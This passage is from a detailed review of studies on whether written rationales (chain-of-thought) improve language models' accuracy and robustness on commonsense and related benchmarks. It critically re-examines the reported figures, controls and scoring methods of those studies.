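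The size of the effect for any one model is hard to trust. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.9% to 68.5% when it wrote a rationale, the largest loss among the 14 models. Dhaini and colleagues later tested the same model zero-shot with and without rationales on 310 questions from ECQA, which reuses CommonsenseQA's questions, and its accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.9% with a rationale. GPT-4o-mini lost 1.4 points in the earlier study and gained 0.6 in the later one. The two teams worded their prompts differently and used different numbers of questions, which could easily explain a swing of a point or two, but Llama's seven-point swing is more surprising.

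Some scores also suggest trouble with the form of the answers. Llama 2 7B got 31.2% of the StrategyQA questions right with direct prompting, although guessing would get about half. With rationales, it got 39.5%, a gain of 8 points but still below chance. Leaving this model out lowers the average StrategyQA gain only slightly, to 4.0 points. Phi-3 Small scored above 80% on CommonsenseQA but about 40% on Social IQa with either prompt, where guessing would get a third right. The cause isn't obvious, because Sprague and colleagues adapted their answer extraction to each model and dataset to keep unreadable answers rare, but knowing less about social life seems unlikely to explain the gap.

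Rationales lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.3 to 5.2 points on each of the five datasets, but raised Claude 3 Haiku's on four of them. Because the effect differs between models, the average over 14 models doesn't reliably predict how rationales will affect another one.

### Why StrategyQA gains more

Sprague and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing problem solving into planning, which sets out the steps, and execution, which carries them out. On many of the mathematics and logic datasets they tested, a written plan alone did not account for most of the gain, and the model also had to write out the execution. This makes sense for long calculations, where each line uses the result of the one before. In most cases, having a program execute the plan instead worked even better.

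CommonsenseQA questions need little of this kind of bookkeeping. One of their examples asks where on a river someone could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and writing more carefully won't help a person who doesn't think of one. StrategyQA falls in between. On the question about Aristotle's laptop, a rationale states the dates before the model compares them, but the comparison is easy, so Sprague and colleagues expect the benefit to be small. They add that a gain on StrategyQA is not very surprising, because the dataset was designed for methods that break a question into steps.

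The explanation fits the commonsense results, but its direct evidence comes from mathematics and logic. The study did not separate planning from execution on commonsense questions, which would be difficult because there is no agreed way to turn the cup and the river into a formal plan. The WinoGrande results also count slightly against the explanation, because ten of the 14 models improved even though deciding which of two things a sentence refers to involves less calculation than StrategyQA.

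None of the 14 models is a reasoning model, but several tended to write out their steps anyway. The direct prompts therefore told them to answer immediately, and the team checked that the answer came early in the output. Because training for reasoning may change a model's direct answers as well as its rationales, the figures above are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current model would lose with reasoning turned off.

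### Which rationales the worked examples contain

In few-shot prompts, the choice of rationales can affect accuracy more than whether the examples include rationales. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*. They wrote rationales for four to six examples, had PaLM 540B generate 1,024 new ones for each example, and kept those that reached the correct answer. Replacing a single human-written rationale with a generated one, while keeping the example questions and answers fixed, changed accuracy substantially. The replacements often gave higher accuracy than the originals, and on three of the four datasets the human-written rationales gave lower accuracy than no rationales.

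Wang and colleagues call rationale prompts brittle because a rationale can be true, sensible and well written and still work badly in a prompt, and a researcher can't tell by reading it. Their four datasets test sentence inference, reading, word meaning and sentiment, so the finding needs separate support for commonsense questions. On film-review sentiment, adding human rationales cut accuracy from 94.6% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that PaLM had seen similar questions and answers so often in training that it did best by recalling them. The same could be true of CommonsenseQA, which has been public since 2018. Sprague and colleagues did not control for such exposure either.

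Dhaini and colleagues made the fullest comparison of rationales from different sources on commonsense questions. They built each model's prompts from questions it had answered wrongly without examples, hoping these would correct it. The rationales came from the model itself, from ECQA's human annotators, from GPT-4o-mini or from o3-mini, a reasoning model. All four sources had the right answer when writing. The team ran each prompt five times on the 310 questions, leaving out the six that served as examples. The last column gives the standard deviation across runs, as reported in the study's summary table.

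| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Mean | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | 77.8% | 82.6% | 75.1% | 68.4% | 76.0% | 1.1 |
| Zero-shot, rationale | 78.4% | 81.6% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 75.6% | 1.5 |
| Six examples, no rationales | 82.6% | 83.2% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% | 1.4 |
| Six examples, self-written rationales | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 75.3% | 4.5 |
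| Six examples, human rationales | 81.4% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 65.9% | 77.3% | 2.9 |
| Six examples, GPT-4o-mini's rationales | 83.2% | 85.9% | 83.1% | 67.6% | 79.9% | 0.4 |
| Six examples, o3-mini's rationales | 83.1% | 85.6% | 79.4% | 63.8% | 78.0% | 0.7 |

On ECQA, only GPT-4o-mini's rationales raise the average above that for solved examples without rationales, and they add 0.8 points. Rationales from the other three sources lower it. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that adding rationales to examples often improves accuracy in tasks where the model picks from fixed answers, but they base this on five datasets, and the large gains are on sarcasm and Boolean logic. In the logic set, GPT-4o-mini's rationales raise the average from 67.1% to 90.0%. The ECQA results alone give little support for adding rationales.

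The 0.8-point lead is smaller than the 1.4-point spread for examples without rationales, though this comparison is a little too harsh because the spread describes single runs and an average of five varies less. The per-model figures in the study's appendix also imply a smaller spread, of about 0.6 points. The number of questions is a more serious limitation. With 304 remaining questions, 0.8 points is between two and three questions per model. If two prompts differ in whether they produce the right answer on a tenth of the questions, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points for one model, and running the same questions again doesn't remove it. The average also hides differences between models, since GPT-4o-mini's rationales raise the two Llama models' accuracy by 2.7 and 3.9 points but lower Mistral 7B's by 3.9.

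The loss with self-written rationales is larger, at 3.8 points below plain examples, but over half of it comes from Llama 70B, whose accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points. Four runs near 83% and one near 40% would produce both this standard deviation and the model's average of 74.5%, so a single failed run may be responsible. Without Llama 70B, the loss is 2.2 points.

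The self-written condition also differs from the others in its prompt, which asks for the answer first and a three-step explanation afterwards, but then gives examples with the rationale before the answer. The prompts for human and external rationales consistently ask for the explanation first. This inconsistency might lower accuracy regardless of who wrote the rationales, so the results can't show that models are bad at explaining things to themselves.

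It is also unclear how much the correctness of these rationales matters. For questions a model had answered incorrectly, Dhaini and colleagues tried both its original rationale, which argued for the wrong answer, and a new one it wrote for the right answer. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the corrected rationales, but on ECQA it was 3.5 points lower. Llama 70B accounted for most of that drop, so it is weak evidence that incorrect rationales make good examples. Still, the ECQA results give no sign that the four models learned much common sense from the content of the six correct rationales.

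### Rationales that belong to other questions

If models use the content of the example rationales, swapping rationales between examples should lower accuracy. In such a prompt, the answer to the question about Lena's umbrella would still be the bathtub, but its rationale might be that a frisbee in play floats on air.

For this test, Dhaini and colleagues started from examples whose self-written rationales had scored highest on the first of their two faithfulness tests. They kept the questions and answers but replaced the rationales with random ones from elsewhere in ECQA or from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Each accuracy below for swapped rationales is the accuracy with matched rationales plus the reported change.

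| Source of the rationales | Matched | Swapped within ECQA | Change (points) | Taken from e-SNLI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 80.4% | | | | |
| The model itself | 76.5% | 70.3% | −6.2 | | |
| People | 77.4% | 77.6% | +0.2 | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 64.6% | −12.4 | 68.9% | −8.1 |
| o3-mini | 76.2% | 76.0% | −0.2 | | |

The models were between 3.0 and 4.2 points more accurate when the prompt gave the six questions and answers without rationales (first row) than when it added matched rationales from any source. Swapping the rationales lowered accuracy much further for two of the four kinds. With GPT-4o-mini's swapped rationales, accuracy was almost 16 points lower than with no rationales.

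The larger changes exceed the spread between runs. Swapping GPT-4o-mini's rationales changed accuracy by 12.4 points, while the standard deviation averaged 5.1 points across the models before swapping and was 1.3 points after. The 8.1-point loss from e-SNLI rationales is also well outside what five runs would produce by chance, though its spread of 4.3 points makes the exact size uncertain. The 6.2-point loss for self-written rationales is less certain, because Llama 70B was again erratic with the matched versions. The 0.2-point changes for human and o3-mini rationales are too small to distinguish from zero.

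Those two zeros are doubtful evidence that models ignore the content of these rationales, because the baseline may be too low. Mistral 7B averaged 57.5% with o3-mini's matched rationales, with a standard deviation of 24.4 points. Four runs near 70% and one near 10% would give those numbers. Since 10% is worse than guessing among five options, such a run would suggest a problem with the format of the answers. If there was such a run, it lowered the average for matched rationales by about three points, and without it the swap would have shown a loss of about that size. Mistral 7B's results with human rationales have the same problem. Without Mistral 7B, human, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini rationales also do almost as well as no rationales, so the first row's lead depends heavily on one small model.

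There is no similarly simple explanation for why accuracy fell so much more when GPT-4o-mini's rationales were swapped than when o3-mini's were. Both sets are short explanations of the correct option, averaging 39 and 30 words. Oddly, rationales from e-SNLI, which are unrelated to the questions, also did less damage than rationales from other ECQA questions. Perhaps a model can easily disregard an explanation on the wrong subject, while one that argues for a plausible household object teaches it that its answer needn't follow from its reasons. However, the swap results are averages over four models, so a collapse in one of them could produce the same pattern.

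Exchanging rationales is an extreme way to damage a prompt. In ordinary use, a prompt is more likely to contain a rationale with one irrelevant or mistaken step. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) studied this milder case in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* According to Dhaini and colleagues, Zhou's team added artificial noise to rationales that still belonged to the task, to see how models respond to subtle changes in quality. The 12-point loss after a full exchange therefore shouldn't be taken as the loss to expect from an occasional faulty step.

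### Voting over many rationales

Because nobody can tell beforehand which rationales will work, Wang and colleagues proposed using many and choosing the final answer by vote. The simplest version, self-consistency, samples many outputs from one prompt. Two other versions vary the prompt as well as sampling outputs: one shuffles the worked examples, and the other replaces a human rationale in the examples with a generated one. Each vote used 40 outputs. They also tested the two varied-prompt versions with only the model's most likely output for each prompt, so that all the variation came from the prompts.

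OpenBookQA is the nearest of their datasets to everyday questions. GPT-3 here is a version that OpenAI had trained further on computer code.

| Prompt | PaLM 540B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples without rationales, one output | 84.4% | 81.4% |
| Examples with human rationales, one output | 86.4% | 80.4% |
| Shuffled examples, vote over most likely outputs | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Replaced rationales, vote over most likely outputs | 87.4% | 85.4% |
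| Self-consistency | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Shuffled examples, vote over sampled outputs | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| Replaced rationales, vote over sampled outputs | 90.0% | 87.0% |

A single rationale raised PaLM's accuracy by 2 points and lowered GPT-3's by 1. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, as they would with 500 questions, so neither difference is much larger than its likely error. In both models, all three methods that vote over sampled outputs scored 5.6 to 7.0 points higher than prompting with examples without rationales. The three methods differed little from each other, so Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling the output is the essential part and that varying the prompt adds little beyond that.

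The comparison favours the votes because they had 40 attempts at each question and direct prompting had one. Sprague and colleagues make the same objection to rationale prompting in general, since even one rationale takes more computation than a one-letter answer. They suggest giving direct prompting as much computation, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts. Without that test, some of the 5.6-point gain on PaLM could come from voting alone, without rationales. Voting among direct answers might help less, because a model that answers "bathtub" without a rationale has fewer ways to reach a different answer, but this is a guess.

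Voting clearly raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, but that doesn't show that the prompts became less brittle. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this on sentence inference, using three wordings of the question. With one rationale and answer per question, accuracy was 68.8%, 67.9% and 68.3%. With self-consistency, it was 78.5%, 76.6% and 76.9%. Self-consistency was about nine points better on every wording, but its scores varied by 1.9 points instead of 0.9. With only three wordings and one dataset, that difference in variation may well be chance. They also warn that generated rationales tend to copy the style of the human ones they started from, so 40 outputs may be less varied than they look.

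## Experiments that change the question

Rationales might help with altered questions even if they add little accuracy on the originals. Suppose Lena's question is changed to read "Lena coems home with a wte umbrella". A model that first writes that a wet umbrella will drip has corrected "wte" before it chooses a place. But writing a rationale can also hurt accuracy, because a model that misreads a word may write several sentences based on the mistake. The largest experiment on commonsense questions can't show which effect is larger, because it changed the scoring and the number of examples along with the rationale. A better-controlled experiment, mostly on examination questions, found that rationales reduced the accuracy drop by less than half a point.

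### Seven ways to rework a question

Li and colleagues built HellaSwag-Pro from 1,600 questions in which a model picks the ending that follows a short passage. The English questions come from HellaSwag, and the Chinese ones from a new set of 12,000 that the language model Qwen-Max drafted and people filtered. Qwen-Max then reworked each of the 1,600 questions in seven ways, and annotators checked the resulting 11,200 variants. In one original question, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the right ending is that she lifts the weight over her head.

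| Type | What happens to the barbell question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | The passage and the right ending get new wording | The same ending, reworded |
| Reverse conversion | The question gives the lift and asks what came before | She walked to the barbell and grabbed the pole |
| Causal inference | The question gives the whole event and asks for the reason | She is exercising |
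| Sentence ordering | The sentences appear shuffled | Walk, bend, lift |
| Scenario refinement | The lady changes her mind about lifting | An ending that used to be wrong |
| Negative transformation | The passage ends with "The lady will not" | The least plausible ending |
| Critical testing | The lady has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout | None of the endings |

Only restatement keeps the original answer. Scenario refinement, negation and critical testing should change the answer. Reverse conversion, causal inference and sentence ordering create a new question about the same event, with the original ending as part of the question.

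Li and colleagues tested 41 models. The table shows some of their results with direct prompting, averaged over the two languages.

| | Original questions | Variants | Drop (points) | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% | −0.9 | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 69.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 90.6% | 73.7% | 16.8 | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% | 17.2 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 69.6% | 19.6 | 64.4% |
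| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 20.2 | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.1% | 45.0% | 24.2 | 31.7% |

The human figures come from three people who answered 50 of the original questions and their variants, so the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. The figures also contain an error, because people who get 96.0% of originals and 96.9% of variants right must get both right in at least 92.9% of pairs, but the reported figure is 91.0%. The error is too small to change the main finding that people handle the variants about as well as the originals, while the models do not.

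GPT-4o got 77% of the variants right when it had answered the original question correctly, and 68% when it hadn't. This small gap casts doubt on Li and colleagues' view that failure on a variant is a sign that the model hasn't grasped the underlying commonsense fact. If the variants mainly tested that fact, knowing it should make a bigger difference. Much of the difficulty probably comes from what the variant adds, such as a negation or a shuffled order. Trouble with these additions is still a weakness worth measuring, but it is different from failing because a character's name changed.

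Faulty variants may account for some of the drop. When the researchers rechecked 100 finished variants, 95 followed the guidelines. Scenario refinement looks the most doubtful. In the barbell example, the lady decides not to lift, and the intended answer seems to be that she "swings and lands in her arms", which is hard to defend against "pulls the barbell forward".

### Variants answered with and without rationales

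Li and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting and worked examples can strengthen robustness. They base this on the accuracy of the open models on the variants. With direct prompting, the average was 44.8%. With a zero-shot request for an English rationale it was lower, at 37.6%, and with three worked examples it was much higher, at 65.5%. (Judging by the scores of individual models, the summary table swaps two of its direct-prompting averages, but correcting this moves the overall figure only to 44.6%.)

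The rationale alone lowered average accuracy, and accuracy improved only when the prompt also included examples. Direct prompting was not tested with examples, and its scores came from option probabilities instead of written answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rationale alone.

Zero-shot rationale prompting failed badly for some models, for reasons that have little to do with common sense. On the English variants, DeepSeek 67B scored 41% with direct prompting, 11% with a zero-shot rationale and 71% with three examples. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that the grader often found no usable answer. The open models in this comparison are base versions, which were not trained to follow instructions, and the three examples show them the answer format. Similarly, in the Chinese results, five of the seven Qwen2.5 models scored exactly 0% on scenario refinement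 when the prompt asked for a Chinese rationale without examples, which would be almost impossible if they named an option each time.

The larger Qwen2.5 models handled the zero-shot prompt better, so their results are more informative. The table shows English scores averaged over the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B models.

| Type of variant | Direct | Rationale, zero-shot | Rationale, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
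| Problem restatement | 83.5% | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| Causal inference | 65.5% | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| Sentence ordering | 62.5% | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| Critical testing | 42.0% | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| Scenario refinement | 34.0% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| Reverse conversion | 28.5% | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Negative transformation | 5.0% | 48.5% | 79.3% |
| All seven | 45.9% | 60.5% | 73.0% |

For these models, asking for a rationale raised accuracy on six types without any examples. The largest gain is on negation, where direct prompting scored 5%, far below guessing. The scoring method explains this score better than a failure to understand "not", which would still leave a model right now and then. The method attaches each ending to the passage and picks the most probable text, and a sentence about lifting a barbell remains fairly probable after "The lady will not". Grammar may add to the problem. In the printed example,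 the right ending begins with "swings", which doesn't fit after "will not", while two of the wrong endings do. The 43-point gain from rationales on negation may come largely from letting the model answer in words. Leaving negation out would reduce these models' average drop under direct prompting from 23 points to 16.

Restatement is the only type that tests whether a model keeps its answer when the wording changes, and there the zero-shot rationale lowered accuracy by 8 points. But with direct prompting, the four models scored 83.5% on the restated English questions and only 69.0% on the originals, and rewording alone shouldn't make the questions that much easier. Qwen-Max reworded the passage and the right ending but left the wrong endings alone, so the right ending may have stood out because its style matched the passage. The Chinese results support this explanation. Qwen-Max had also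 drafted the Chinese originals, and the same models scored 68.3% on the restated Chinese questions and 69.3% on the originals. A method that compares the probabilities of endings would benefit more from a match in style than a model that reasons about the content, which might explain the 8-point loss.

Compared with the zero-shot rationale, prompting with three examples raised accuracy by 13 points on the restated questions and by an average of 12 points on the other six types. The gains are similar, so the examples seem to help the model answer this kind of question in general, perhaps with fewer formatting failures, rather than make it more robust to the harder edits.

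The accuracy drop under rationale prompting is harder to establish, because the per-model tables for rationale prompts omit scores on the original questions and give only those on the seven variants and their average. In some cases, the variant scores still limit how large the drop could be. With three examples and a rationale, Qwen2.5 72B scored 75% on the English variants, so its drop was at most 25 points, which would require a perfect score on the originals. Its drop under direct prompting was 24 points. If it scored about 89% on the originals, as GPT-4o did with direct prompting, the drop would be about 14 points. The whole procedure was therefore probably more robust than direct prompting for this model, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the rationale itself.

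Scenario refinement scores in English also improved less with model size than one would expect. With the same three-example prompt, the score rose from 54% for the 7B model to 58% for the 72B model in English, and from 53% to 73% in Chinese. A larger model should be better at following a change of plan in either language, so some of the official English answers may be wrong or debatable, and better reasoning would not raise the score on questions whose official answer is wrong.

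### Typing errors, extra spaces and paraphrases

Most everyday changes to a question are less elaborate than those in HellaSwag-Pro. People mistype, leave words out or phrase things differently. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied such changes to existing tests, with edits in four groups:

- Word-level edits add typing errors or extra spaces, delete common words such as "of", and split or merge words.
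- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases reword the question with the help of GPT-4o.

None of these edits should change the right answer. As a check, GPT-5 compared 2,400 questions with their edited versions, covering the four kinds of edit most likely to damage meaning. It flagged only five as having lost something essential, for example because the edit had split "greater than". Three experts also labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs in 94% of cases. Because so few edits were faulty, a wrong answer to an edited question is much easier to interpret here than in HellaSwag-Pro.

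The table gives zero-shot results for five of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the accuracy drop, in points, for the most damaging edit in its group, so a typical edit lowers accuracy less.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
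| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits hurt every model, and larger models were only modestly more robust. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, and raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing by a language model may standardize the wording and make questions easier. This fits the odd result on restated questions in HellaSwag-Pro. Tests that use machine-written paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much rewording by people would hurt accuracy.

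None of the six benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA) is primarily a commonsense test. ARC comes closest, with school-science questions like those in OpenBookQA. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, also overlaps with everyday knowledge. The other four cover academic subjects, mathematics and formal logic.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from editing the same question rather than differences in difficulty between questions. Editing accounted for more than half of the variation on MMLU and GPQA, but difficulty mattered more on ARC and TruthfulQA. The combined results for all six benchmarks may therefore overstate how sensitive models are to edits of everyday questions.

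The team tested rationale prompting with Claude Opus 4.5 on the six benchmarks, using questions with typing errors, deleted common words and extra spaces between words. This comparison has all four measurements, unlike the HellaSwag-Pro one. The last column shows how much the share of wrong answers grew.

| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
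| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 35% |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 34% |
| Gain | 1.02 points | 1.43 points | 0.41 | |

Rationales raised accuracy by about a point on the original questions and slightly more on the edited ones, so most of their advantage on the edited questions was already present on the originals. Editing the questions lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without a rationale and by 0.41 points less with one. Romanou and colleagues call this a 17% reduction in the drop, but it is 15%. Wrong answers became about a third more common with either prompt, so rationales barely reduced the relative increase in errors.

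A regression that also allowed for differences between benchmarks and types of edit gave a somewhat larger estimate of 0.7 or 0.8 points (the text and the table differ slightly), with a standard error of about 0.3. So the effect is probably not zero, but it is too small to matter much when choosing a prompt. It is also an average over benchmarks that behaved differently. Chain of thought hardly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, one of the two benchmarks closest to common sense.

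The comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the rationale. The standard instruction for multiple-choice questions, given in the paper's appendix, tells the model that it "can do any reasoning" before giving a tagged answer. If the condition without chain of thought used this instruction, Claude may have written some reasons there too, and the true effect of rationales could be larger. The team also dropped every question for which it couldn't extract an answer. This is fair to both prompts, but it hides any cases where an edit or a long rationale left the model without a readable answer. The result also comes from a single 2025 model, which answered each version of a question once.

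### Edits that damage the reasoning too

Romanou and colleagues asked why the protection was so weak. A misspelt question might lead to worse reasoning, which then can't make up for the misspelling. To test this, they had GPT-5 score each rationale from 0 to 100 for coherence, completeness, clarity and how well it supported an answer. The average overall score was about 89 for the original questions and 2 to 3 points lower for the edited ones. Higher scores were also associated with correct answers on all six benchmarks. They conclude that reasoning can protect a model mainly when the edit leaves the reasoning intact.

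The judge could see the correct answer, which weakens the evidence for a link between quality and accuracy. The team told the judge to ignore whether the model was right and removed the final answer from each rationale. But a rationale for the wardrobe still reveals the model's choice, and a judge who knows that the answer is the bathtub may find it less coherent. This could also explain part of the lower score on edited questions, since the model got more of those wrong. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because if wrong answers scored 40 points lower than right ones, the extra errors would lower the average by only about one point.

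A badly garbled question could cause both poor reasoning and wrong answers, so even a perfectly measured link between them wouldn't show that the reasoning caused the wrong answers. To test this, an experimenter could give the model the edited question together with the rationale it wrote for the original. If accuracy recovered, the damaged rationale would have been a major cause of the errors.

### Correcting the question before answering it

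If rationales help by restoring a garbled question, it may be simpler to ask for the restoration directly. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) propose a two-stage method for this. In the first stage, a language model sees pairs of damaged and intact questions and writes an instruction for repairing the damaged ones. The answering model uses this instruction to repair each new question. In the second, a language model writes another instruction, based on repaired questions and their answers, to guide the answering. They argue that a single prompt would have to repair the question and reason about it at the same time.

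They report that the method improves robustness on arithmetic, commonsense and logical questions. The table gives their results on six arithmetic datasets, so it is only indirect evidence about common sense. The automatic instruction in the third column came from a similar procedure that does not repair the question.

| Edit | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Automatic instruction | Repair, then guide |
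|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or changed letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 82.3% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Words replaced by sound-alikes | 72.2% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 62.4% | 74.0% |

On the first four edits, chain of thought improved on the standard prompt by 1.5 to 6.8 points, and the two-stage method, which repairs the question first, added up to 2.7 points more. When the edit added an irrelevant fact, chain of thought didn't help at all, while the two-stage method raised accuracy by about 15 points. For example, one problem says that Ruby is six times older than Sam, and the edit adds that she once bought a clock for $45. A model that reasons step by step may use the clock's price in its calculation, but restoring the original question requires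 it to leave the clock out.

The whole 15-point gain shouldn't be credited to the repair, because the second stage also changes the answering prompt. The automatic instruction is a rough control for this change. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points over the standard prompt with irrelevant facts, and the two-stage method added another 11.6. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the repair, although the two-stage method used a different instruction from the control.

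These results don't show whether chain of thought made the answers more robust, because Mu and colleagues measured every drop from 84.3%, the standard prompt's accuracy on unedited questions. The 4.1-point drop they list for chain of thought on questions with shuffled letters is therefore not a drop from its own accuracy on unedited questions. If that accuracy was 88%, the drop would be almost 8 points, which is larger than the standard prompt's 6.8. The standard prompt also may not have been direct prompting. The model used it to solve 75.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems, which would be surprisingly good without writing out its reasoning.

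The test also used the same five kinds of edit that the method was trained to repair, so people who make other kinds of typing errors might benefit less.

Repairing commonsense questions is also riskier, because relevant details can look like distractions. In an arithmetic problem, the price of a clock clearly has nothing to do with anyone's age. But if someone adds that Lena's bathtub is full of clean laundry, removing that sentence would change the best answer. The scenario refinement questions in HellaSwag-Pro depend on this kind of detail. Rewriting can lower accuracy in other ways too. On the Chinese variants, Li and colleagues asked open models to translate each question into English before reasoning about it. With three worked examples, average accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 69.3% when the models reasoned in English without translating first. Translation is harder than fixing a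 typing error, so this result isn't direct evidence against the repair method, but it shows that an extra rewriting step can lower accuracy far more than typing errors usually do.

### The order of the options

Romanou and colleagues cite several studies in which reordering the options changed accuracy, though their own edits don't change the order. A rationale might reduce this sensitivity to order if the model chooses "bathtub" in words before looking for the matching letter. It might not help if, for example, the model discusses option (A) first and then finds reasons to keep it.

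Option order also complicates the HellaSwag-Pro comparison. HellaSwag's usual scoring method judges each ending separately, so the order can't matter. Under the rationale prompts, the model gets all the endings in a list and answers with a letter. For several types of variant, the guidelines for annotators were to put the right option first. One of the printed examples has its answer at (B), so the team must have moved at least some of the right options afterwards. If many right answers stayed at (A), models biased towards that letter would have scored higher under rationale prompting only.

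A fair test would put the right answer in every position, with and without a rationale, and ask the model for a letter each time. It would then compare how often the model's answer flips with how often it flips across repeated runs in the original order.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table, a baseline is matched if the prompts with and without rationales were tested with the same model, questions, examples and scoring, and both have a clean score.

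| Study | Change to the question | Questions | Matched baseline | Effect of rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Restatement | English HellaSwag, four Qwen2.5 models | No: different scoring, no clean score with rationales | Accuracy 8 points lower, zero-shot |
| Li and colleagues | The six other types | English HellaSwag, four Qwen2.5 models | No, for the same reasons | Accuracy 18 points higher, zero-shot |
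| Li and colleagues | All seven types | English and Chinese, all open models | No, and only the rationale prompts had examples | Accuracy 7 points lower zero-shot, 21 higher with three examples |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typing errors, deleted words, extra spaces | Six benchmarks, none mainly commonsense | Largely, though the prompt without chain of thought may have allowed reasoning | Drop 0.4 points smaller |
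| Mu and colleagues | Spelling, look-alike characters, word order, sound-alikes | Arithmetic | No clean score with rationales | Accuracy 1.5 to 6.8 points higher |
| Mu and colleagues | Irrelevant facts | Arithmetic | No clean score with rationales | Accuracy 0.5 points lower |

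## Training experiments on shortcuts and unfamiliar data

A model can choose the bathtub for Lena's umbrella even if it has learned nothing about drainage. If "bathtub" was the right option unusually often in its training data, the model may just favour the word, which will make it fail on questions where the bathtub is a wrong option. Several studies have tested whether training a model on rationales as well as answers prevents this. Unlike prompting, training changes the model's weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when someone prompts an already trained model for a rationale.

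### How a shortcut gets into a dataset

A word can become a cue by accident, or because of how people wrote the questions. For example, crowd workers who have to add wrong options to CommonsenseQA questions might reuse a few favourite words, and a model could learn to avoid options that contain them. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build datasets, traces many shortcuts to the design of the task and to vague instructions for the people who label the data. Training rewards a model for using such a cue as much as for using the intended knowledge, since both predict the right option. Only data where the cue is missing or misleading can show which one the model relies on.

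A study of four commonsense tasks, cited in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (2022), found that most of the datasets also let models rely on surface cues.

Training a model on rationales might weaken a shortcut, because writing that wet umbrellas drip and bathtubs drain requires it to learn something that also applies to raincoats and showers. But the model could also learn to choose "bathtub" because of a word cue and separately learn to write a suitable sentence about drainage. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) found in *Reasoning in Transformers* that a model trained to write whole proofs in propositional logic still used shortcuts. A system that learned single proof steps and used a separate program to check them avoided the known shortcuts, but everyday questions have no equivalent of a proof checker.

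### Training on answers followed by rationales

The most direct evidence on commonsense questions comes from *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* by Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022). They trained six small models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on CommonsenseQA and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others also learned to produce a human-written rationale after it. For CommonsenseQA, these rationales were usually the ECQA facts that support the right option. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 7,598 examples for CommonsenseQA and from 1,000 to 100,000 for inference.

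Ross and colleagues did not plant any shortcuts. They searched the training data for words that occurred in right answers more often than chance would explain, and flagged those with a z-score above 2. On five-option questions, if a word occurs in *n* options and *k* of them are right, the score is roughly

$$z = \frac{k - n/5}{\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{1}{5} \cdot \frac{4}{5}}}.$$

For instance, a word that occurs in 25 options should be in about five right answers, give or take two. If it were in 12 right answers, its score would be 3.5, the score they report for "fountain", the highest in CommonsenseQA. They called a test question easy if the flagged words pointed to the right option, and hard if they pointed to a wrong one. A model that relies on the flagged words should do much worse on the hard questions.

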